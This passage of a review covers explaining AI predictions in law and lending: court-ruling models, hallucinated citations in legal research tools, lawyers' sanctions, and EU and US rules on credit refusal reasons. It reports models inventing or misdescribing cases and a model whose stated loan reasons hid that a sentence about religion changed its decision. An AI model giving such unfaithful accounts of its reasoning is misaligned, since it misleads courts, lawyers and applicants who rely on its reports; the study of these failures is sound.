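3. Ask an expert on the Court which of the recorded words could play a part in legal reasoning. The expert rejected "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "mr", among others.
4. Retrain the language model so that its internal numbers contain as little information as possible about the rejected words, the length of the text and the accused country.

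The last step is called adversarial training. For each irrelevant signal $k$, a small extra network tries to guess the signal from the model's internal numbers, while the training of the main model minimises

$$L_{\text{outcome}}-\sum_k\lambda_k L_k$$

$L_{\text{outcome}}$ is the model's error in predicting the ruling, $L_k$ is the extra network's error in predicting signal $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much weight that signal gets. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the extra networks' errors rise, so training pushes the model to discard the signals.

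The researchers then compared the paragraphs with the highest attribution scores to those an expert had marked. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring paragraphs and counted the matches.

| Prediction task | Random paragraphs (%) | Original model (%) | After all four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Court found any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
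| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| The same, given the articles the applicant alleged | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

On the first task, the original model's predictions were fairly accurate, but its top paragraphs matched the expert's choices hardly better than random ones did. The four steps improved the match with little change in accuracy, though the expert had still marked fewer than half of the top paragraphs. The figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about three points. For the first task, the same expert sorted the words and marked the paragraphs, so part of the improvement may reflect one person's views.

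Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 non-violations in the 2019 training data were real. They built a cleaner dataset, trained a classifier on it and tested two methods that extract evidence spans. One of them, MaRC, scored 0.78 for comprehensiveness and 0.61 for sufficiency on rescaled versions of the deletion tests, in which higher is better. Random spans scored 0.45 and 0.25.

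A legal expert then read the spans from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. In seven cases, MaRC's spans neither supported that conclusion nor gave enough information to reach it. For the other method, ISR, this was true in nine. Many spans were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". A second expert had marked passages in the same cases by hand, mostly whole paragraphs. The first expert found these a much better basis for reaching the Court's conclusion, even though they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's spans.

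In the example Namazov and colleagues give from an eviction case, more than half of ISR's 25 fragments include a paragraph number. The classifier may therefore still rely on the numbering or the text's length, although the researchers did not test this.

### When lawyers mark different passages

Comparing a model's passages with an expert's assumes that another expert would choose roughly the same ones. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to read the facts of 40 cases, predict the outcome for each alleged violation and highlight the text that supported their prediction. Across the resulting 76 pairs of a case and an article, the lawyers' average agreement on what to highlight was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

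On average, one lawyer highlighted about 175 words per thousand and the other about 135. If they had chosen words at random, they would have shared about 24. An agreement of 0.24 corresponds to about 55 shared words, so the second lawyer would have highlighted about 80 words that the first did not.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. The Court's database often omits an applicant's secondary complaints, and agreement on these was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the others. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, on fair trials, because the lawyers didn't know which of its many parts the applicant had relied on. Better instructions could fix these problems. But the Convention is deliberately abstract, so lawyers can often justify an outcome in more than one way. The lawyers also said they sometimes chose the same facts but interpreted them differently, and highlighting can't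 show that difference.

Xu and colleagues also tested six models, whose agreement with either lawyer was between 0.09 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lawyers' agreement with each other was only 0.24, so the models did clearly worse than a lawyer but got up to halfway from chance to the agreement one would expect from another lawyer. The models that also read the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better but did not agree more with the lawyers.

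A test against one lawyer's highlights penalises a model for choosing a passage that another lawyer would have chosen. Researchers can reduce this problem in two ways, although both measure only plausibility. They can collect highlights from several lawyers and report how well the lawyers agree. They can also ask a lawyer whether the model's passages support the outcome, as Namazov and colleagues did, which allows for more than one good answer.

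### Explaining a prediction by precedent

Valvoda and Cotterell propose explaining a prediction through past cases, because lawyers and judges already argue from precedent. A lawyer compares the new case with cases their side won and explains how it differs from cases their side lost. A prediction model has learned only from the past cases in its training data, so explaining its prediction this way means finding which of those cases influenced it.

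The direct way to find out is to remove one training case, retrain the model and see how its prediction changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, this would take more than 8,000 rounds of training. Valvoda and Cotterell instead use influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a training case slightly more weight:

$$\iota(z,z')=-\nabla\ell_{z'}(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{z}(\theta)$$

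Here $z$ is the past case, $z'$ is the new one, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. $\ell_z$ and $\ell_{z'}$ are the model's errors on the two cases, and $\nabla$ describes how each error changes when the numbers change. $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current numbers, which determines how far they would move if the past case had more weight. If the result is negative, that extra weight would reduce the error on the new case, so the past case moved the model towards the right outcome.

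They compared these influence scores with two sets of precedents. One contained past cases in which applicants had alleged the same violations, and the other only cases the Court had cited in its judgment. The table gives the correlations for the model with the highest overall correlation.

| Past case | Same violations alleged | Cited by the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, as in the new case | 0.180 | 0.013 |
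| No violation, as in the new case | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Violation, unlike the new case | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| No violation, unlike the new case | −0.023 | −0.002 |

Even the highest correlation is weak, and it may have little to do with legal reasoning. Training on a case with a violation of Article 3 would tend to push a model towards predicting violations of Article 3, whether or not the new case has similar facts. The correlations with cited cases are close to zero partly because the Court cites so few of the possible cases. The models also made almost no use of cases with a different outcome, which judges use to explain why a new case is an exception. More accurate predictions did not mean better use of precedent, as the most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, compared with 0.137 for the least accurate one.

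An influential past case can mislead a lawyer in the same way as an influential word. The model may connect two cases because both involve overcrowded prisons or because both contain the word "represented", and the influence score doesn't show which. A lawyer given a list of influential cases therefore still has to work out which similarities matter in law. Valvoda and Cotterell suggest building models that explicitly select precedents before making a prediction.

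### Legal reasoning written by large models

Large language models can write the whole argument, including the rule, the facts and the precedents. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression. In these cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with the right and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The model received the facts and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases and rated how comprehensive each step was.

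| Instructions to the model | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the four steps | 3.95 | 82 |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 77 |
| Steps the model took from the Court's official guide | 4.22 | 77 |

Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 77% of cases, so the predictions show almost no skill. The quality of the reasoning was unrelated to whether the prediction was correct, with average ratings of 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. A lawyer therefore can't take a thorough argument as a sign that the model predicted the ruling correctly.

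The ratings are fairly high, but a closer reading of individual cases revealed serious weaknesses. In *Tergek*, the version with the expert's instructions wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the refusal was unlawful. Such a finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model moved on to the next step without a firm conclusion. It had given weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling, which the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned. It also missed the practical burden on prison staff. Some of the mismatch arose because the model did not receive the parties' submissions, which showed the Court that nobody disputed the lawfulness of the refusal.

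The model reliably cited real paragraphs of the facts, including more than 80% of those that the Court had relied on and that were available to the model. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, so a reader has more to check. Raina and colleagues also used three other language models as raters. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than the students' ratings did, but they correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

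Legal professionals elsewhere have rated models' written judgments very differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 for its written judgment, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The examiners found misplaced reasoning, the wrong panel of judges and a citation of a provision that doesn't exist. By contrast, participants in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) rated a judgment by the older Claude 3 in an invented consumer dispute above one by a human expert. The tasks and standards differed too much for a direct comparison. For example, the Polish examiners deducted points for a missing signature, while the participants in the Indian study valued a clear and detailed text.

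Training can improve the reasoning a model writes. *JPO* (2026) trains a model to go from the facts of a criminal case to the relevant article, the charge and then the sentence. A reviewer with a legal background judged 400 cases without knowing which model had written which text. The reviewer found each of the four steps satisfactory more often for this model than for an ordinarily trained one. The largest gain was in reasoning about the sentence, where the share rated satisfactory rose by 22 percentage points. As with other self-explanations, good ratings don't show that the model used the written argument to reach its predicted sentence.

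### Whether judges' reasons are also rationalisations

Judges may also decide first and find reasons afterwards. Legal realists argue that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case, and Aletras and colleagues say their results are consistent with this view because the facts section predicted rulings best. This is weak evidence, since the Court may word the facts to fit its decision. The Loomis case illustrates the difficulty better. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS score, but nobody can check this by repeating the decision without the score.

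However, a court's written reasons have consequences even if they don't describe how the judge reached the decision. If a court rules that a prison may withhold photocopies because staff can't check large amounts of paper, a prisoner who was refused a single page can argue that this reason doesn't apply. The court then has to allow the complaint or find a relevant difference between the cases. The losing side can also appeal by arguing that a reason misstates the law or the facts. A language model's reasons don't bind it in this way, so it may apply different rules to the same facts on different occasions.

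Appeals are much less effective against motives that a judge leaves out of the written reasons. A judge who is prejudiced against a defendant's nationality can give the seriousness of the offence as the only reason. In Wisconsin, the defendant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. A model is easier to test for such prejudice than a judge, because a researcher can change the nationality in the file and run the model again.

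*Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, surveys 40 papers on explaining legal language models. It distinguishes the legal reasons for an outcome from an account of how the model reached it. Some scholars believe that only the legal reasons need explaining. Resck and colleagues want both explained, because legal reasons alone can't show whether a model is biased.

If a judge adopts a model's draft, the reasons in it become the court's own, and the parties can appeal against them. The judge therefore has to check the draft as carefully as an appeal court would. A judge checking the draft in *Tergek* would have had to ask for a firm conclusion on lawfulness and find out what had happened to the lower court's ruling.

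## Legal research assistants and the sources they cite

A lawyer who files a document with a court signs it and answers for its contents. Most legal arguments rest on authorities, which are the statutes, rules and past decisions that a court must follow or may take into account. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a research assistant built on a language model how much notice a landlord has to give, and the answer cites a decision from 2009. Before relying on the answer, the lawyer has to check that:

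1. The decision exists.
2. It supports the statement in the answer.
3. It is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has overturned it.
4. It applies in this court. A Californian ruling on notice doesn't bind a court in Texas.

The lawyer can check all of this in a legal database without knowing what happened inside the model. Even proof that the model relied on the 2009 decision wouldn't help if the state changed the notice period in 2020. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, because the claim also depends on things such as the date, the court and the stage of the case.

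### From the question to the citation

Legal research assistants usually look for documents before they write, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. **Search:** the tool looks through a legal database for documents whose words or meaning resemble the question.
2. **Selection:** it picks the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the language model.
3. **Writing:** the model writes an answer from the question and the passages.
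4. **Citation:** the tool attaches sources to the statements in the answer.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States. When they asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar.

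Lexis+ AI also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down. The description came from the decision's background material. The model may have received only that part, but Magesh and colleagues couldn't see which passages the tool had selected.

A model can also misread a relevant passage. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to content they created in the game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. At other times, the tool stated a rule from an overruled decision without a citation, which left the reader no link for checking the statement that most needed it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing its answer and left out decisions that Westlaw's database marks as overruled.

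The products tended to fail for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's faulty answers, and reasoning errors to 28%. For the Westlaw tool, poor search contributed to 20% and reasoning errors to 61%.

### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

The first well-known example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York personal injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the citations instead of correcting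 them.

Anyone who looked up *Varghese* in a legal database would have found no such decision, but a real decision that is described wrongly is harder to catch. In one of Magesh's tests, the Westlaw tool wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered "any part" of the loan money, and it attributed this rule to *Robers v. United States*. *Robers* is a real US Supreme Court decision that interprets those words, so a lawyer who checks only the name, court and subject will find nothing wrong. But the Court ruled the opposite, holding that the words refer to the property the banks lost and not to the collateral.

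The false statement may even appear in the cited decision. The Westlaw tool attributed a trial court's view to the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed it. Higher courts routinely describe the ruling under appeal, so a lawyer who finds the sentence and reads no further would wrongly conclude that the tool was right. Doctors faced a similar problem when a passage about the right disease seemed to support a wrong answer.

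LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this is true only in that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real decision by another judge.

### How often the tools are wrong

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024. They had published their plan and questions beforehand, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty questions were about general law, 70 were about law that had changed or differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, another grader with only the written criteria agreed with them 85% of the time.

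An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that was inapplicable or did not support its claim. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main claims. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
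| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 |

In the last column, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. GPT-4, which was given no documents, hallucinated more often than all three products. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often the tools fail in everyday work.

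The products have also changed since then. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* advises caution for this reason, but reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel.

A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, compared three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. The products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%, partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out elements that the graders expected. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products, but the specialised products scored six points higher on average for their sources.

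Vals AI let companies withdraw from its legal research benchmark before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing. So the results don't show whether the Westlaw and Lexis products have improved.

Stricter grading gives much lower scores. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tools for searching the web and case law, and passed an answer only if it met every requirement set by legal experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of 413 questions. A single missing authority was enough to fail an answer, so the failed answers were not necessarily mostly false.

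Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The search method alone made a large difference. On data protection law, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 20% of answers with keyword search and 36% with search by meaning. The 8% figure, for GPT-5 on the civil code, is doubtful because a stricter count that includes only contradicted claims should be no higher, yet it gives 16.6% for the same system.

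Newer models don't reliably invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. The share that pointed to no real case, or to a case with a different name, fell from about 25% for early models to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. These figures exclude misdescribed cases.

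### Sanctions and duties

Charlotin's database includes only matters in which a court addressed the use of AI, and usually only those in which it found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a count of 2,203 by 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42%, somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The true share may be higher, since courts are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one cited for the wrong point.

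Some recent penalties are much larger than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Lawyers can also be responsible for citations they didn't write. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules, including a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute. The local lawyer accepted responsibility and was not fined (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

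The American Bar Association set out lawyers' duties in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything with a court, they have to review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention law that the court has to follow (controlling authority).

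Newer court rules are more specific. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir describes a proposed Texas rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. Demir also describes a similar proposal from the State Bar of California. None of these rules or proposals requires the lawyer to explain how the tool produced its answer.

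### Authorities the tool did not find

Suppose the research assistant gives the tenant's lawyer a notice period of 30 days and cites three decisions. All three exist, support the answer, remain good law and bind the court. But a state statute gives tenants over 65 a 90-day period, and the client is 70. The lawyer can check every citation, find no mistake and still give the client the wrong advice.

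Citations show what supports an answer but not what the search missed. Language models also tend to use whatever they have found, even when it doesn't fit. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a ruling whose description had been blanked out. The models had to choose the right description from five options or answer that none fitted. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Six text-generating models still picked one of the five for 38% to 86% of these passages.

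Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in only 30%, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right description was available. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent for human review even though the right description was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Even when this check catches a poor match, it can't find the missing statute.

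To judge what the search might have missed, the lawyer needs to know which databases the tool searched, what it searched for and how recent the documents were. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) includes being able to inspect the search among its conditions for relying on such tools. A model's own description of its search may be as unreliable as any other self-explanation, so the tool should display a log of the searches it actually ran. If the log shows that the tool searched only court decisions, the tenant's lawyer knows to look through the statutes. Even a complete log can't prove that no other authority exists, so the lawyer still needs to do some independent research.

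### Time saved and time spent checking

Blake (2026), in *Legal Tech Cuts Law Firm Research Hours by 80%*, reports that CoCounsel can reduce the research for a lawsuit from 17–28 hours to 3–5.5 hours. Blake also cites a study of CoCounsel's financial benefits commissioned by Thomson Reuters, which sells the product. Such figures are of little use unless they include the time spent checking CoCounsel's work.

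In an invented example, a lawyer needs 20 hours to research a question by hand, or four hours with a tool before checking its answer. The answer cites 24 decisions, and checking them at 20 minutes each takes eight hours. An independent search for missing authorities takes another three. The total is 15 hours, so the tool saves five hours instead of 16. For a question that would take half an hour by hand, checking three citations at ten minutes each would cancel any saving. Longer answers also take longer to check. In Magesh's test, the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

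Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and 1,300 short texts, many with citation errors that the researchers had inserted. The model found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misdescribed rulings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. A lawyer could use the flags to decide what to read first, but would still have to read the rest. The checker also had trouble when it lacked access to the relevant documents. People without a lawyer have the same problem, since they rarely subscribe to commercial databases.

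If the person filing a document doesn't check the citations, the opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and often cite less familiar cases, so checking them could take more work even if the share of invented citations falls.

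## Refusing credit with a language model

The reasons for refusing a loan exist only in the lender's model and rules, so a refused applicant has nothing to look up, whereas a lawyer can look up a cited decision without knowing how the research tool found it. Both US and EU law require lenders to disclose the reasons for a refusal.

### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, religion, national origin and sex. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. The official comments on the regulation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, require the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored and forbid leaving out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor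 counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "income" without stating how far short it fell.

Congress expected that the duty to state reasons would make lenders less likely to discriminate. It also lets applicants see where they fell short and correct any errors in their records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that ticking reasons on the bureau's sample form is enough only if those reasons are specific and were the principal ones.

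The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it cited the burden on businesses and its plan to reduce enforcement, and called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. The bureau issued a new rule on Regulation B in April 2026, but the official comments on reasons were still in place when Shanklin and colleagues consulted them that June. So a lender that uses a language model still has to give specific reasons, although the bureau is less likely to check them.

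### The right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025. The customer was entitled to learn which of her data the company had used and how, in a form that let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

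The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that an agency's score is itself such a decision if it plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit. The right may therefore apply even if an employee signs the refusal.

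Two newer laws add rights of their own.

| EU rule | When it applies | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, the significance and the expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a review |
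| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender bases a decision with significant adverse effects on a high-risk AI system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The rules under the Consumer Credit Directive have applied since 20 November 2026. They matter for language models because they apply even when automated processing is only part of the decision. If a loan officer reads a model's summary of an application and then makes the decision, the officer's judgment may take the case outside the GDPR right, but the directive still covers it.

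Article 86 covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and others used for purposes such as recruitment and pricing life insurance. It does not cover systems that detect financial fraud, manage critical infrastructure or assess the creditworthiness of companies. It therefore covers a model that reads bank statements to judge whether a person can repay a loan, but not one that checks them for forgery. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the right, so many borrowers will rely on the directive instead. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but later amendments to the timetable for high-risk systems may affect that date for credit scoring.

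### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose an applicant earns €27,000 a year, and a lender's scorecard gives her 585 points when she needs 600. An income of €30,000 would earn her 20 more points, so the lender can tell her that her income was €3,000 too low for approval. She can check the figure, correct it if it is wrong, and apply again if she gets a raise.

Another lender gives a language model her letter and the descriptions of her bank transactions. In the letter, she writes that she was "between jobs from March to May" and started at a bakery in June. The model estimates a 24% risk of default, above the lender's limit of 20%. A feature attribution gives the highest score to "between jobs", so the lender lists those words as the principal reason for the refusal.

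This is a poor reason because the phrase could mean that she lost her job, took a planned break, or was waiting to start a job she had already accepted. She doesn't know which of these the lender is holding against her, so she can't dispute it. The lender could write "gap in employment" instead, but the attribution doesn't show whether the model responded to the gap or to the informal wording. To find out, the lender has to change the letter and run the model again, as in this invented example.

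| What the letter says | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "I was between jobs from March to May" | 24% | Refused |
| "I was unemployed from March to May" | 23% | Refused |
| "My employment was interrupted from March to May" | 18% | Approved |
| "I have worked at the same bakery for five years" | 12% | Approved |

The model responds to the gap, since the risk falls by half when she has worked at the bakery throughout. It also responds to the wording, since the third letter describes the same three months as the first, but more formally, and gets the loan. Giving "gap in employment" as the reason for refusal would be partly true, but would hide the effect of the wording.

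The model would approve the loan if the applicant replaced "between jobs" with "my employment was interrupted", so the change is a valid counterfactual. But it isn't a real remedy, because she is no better able to repay. If the model's first estimate was right, the loan is still too risky, and if it was wrong, the lender should correct the model instead of teaching applicants how to word their letters. Advice on wording would also favour people who can pay somebody to write for them, and it could stop working when the lender updates the model. A reason such as "less than six months in your current job" would give her something to act on, provided the lender has tested that six months would change the result.

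Text also doesn't fit the methods that regulators had in mind. The official comments on Regulation B describe comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. A lender can average these applicants' incomes but not their letters, so it would have to pick a letter for comparison, and that choice would affect which words look important.

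### When wording stands in for a protected trait

Bank-transaction descriptions can reveal traits that a lender may not hold against an applicant. A donation to a mosque suggests a religion, a regular transfer to relatives in Manila suggests a national origin, and maternity pay suggests the applicant's sex. US law also protects people whose income comes from public assistance, so the unemployment benefit on the baker's statement is also sensitive. Any of these entries might affect a model's decision without appearing in its explanation.

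Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested for such hidden influences on loan decisions by seven language models:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests traits that might affect the decision.
2. It rewrites each application in two versions, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
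4. The researchers check whether the approval rates differ by more than chance would explain.
5. They count the influence as hidden if the reasoning cites the trait in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

They used up to 2,500 artificial applications and found these hidden influences:

| Version with more approvals | Models affected | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
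|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

In one pair of credit applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It explained the rejection by saying that the applicant's debt was too high for the income, and the approval by saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. A refusal notice based on this reasoning would cite the debt, a real figure that the applicant could verify, and omit the sentence about religion, which was the only difference between the applications.

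The effects favoured women and minorities, but a lender would still be treating people differently because of protected traits. A penalty for weaker English raises the opposite concern, because it falls mostly on people who grew up speaking another language. A difference of 4.8 percentage points amounts to 48 decisions in every thousand applications.

The study has limits as evidence about real lending because the applications were artificial, the models date from 2025, and rewriting one trait can accidentally change others. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested traits because of this last problem. The method can also find only influences that a person or another model suggests testing. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected the bias in 85% of cases. A lender could run the method on its own applications before using a model, but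 finding no bias would not prove that the model is free of it.

### Stated reasons compared with measured ones

A lender could ask the model which facts count for or against an applicant. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), researchers checked such answers against SHAP values. They gave four small language models loan applications in table form and asked for the probability of repayment. They also asked whether each of the 12 numerical columns had a positive, negative or neutral effect. They then calculated SHAP values for 250 applications to see whether higher values in each column raised or lowered the model's estimate.

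| Model | Columns with matching direction, answer only | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Guessing among the three options would give four matches on average. The researchers suspect that the models answered from what the column names suggest rather than from how they used the columns. In a separate test on company bankruptcies, for example, models gave a positive direction for their most important column when its measured effect was strongly negative.

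With only 12 columns, one answer changes the result by about eight percentage points. The researchers also asked about each column in general, without showing the model an application. A model's answer that debt usually counts against applicants can be correct even if its explanation for refusing a particular person is wrong. The comparison therefore tests the model's general description of how it makes decisions more than the reasons it would give in a refusal notice.

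A related paper by much of the same team, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), says in its summary that such explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP values. Its detailed comparison covers only two columns and three models and finds one clear mismatch, which alone is too little evidence for "often". Gemma's explanation was that a high debt-to-income ratio lowers the chance of repayment, but its SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the chance it predicted.

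Measuring what influenced a language model's decision takes much more computation than asking the model to explain it. The researchers estimate that explaining one application with 21 columns this way takes about 440 runs of the model.

### Writing the letter for another model

In a more cautious arrangement, an ordinary credit model makes the decision, SHAP measures the reasons, and a language model only writes the letter. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on data from the US lender LendingClub. When given the credit model's ranking of its reasons, the language models almost always kept the right ones at the top. When they had to work out the ranking themselves, their lists generally matched it poorly. Worked examples helped when the credit model was a simple weighted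 sum, but not reliably when it was built from decision trees.

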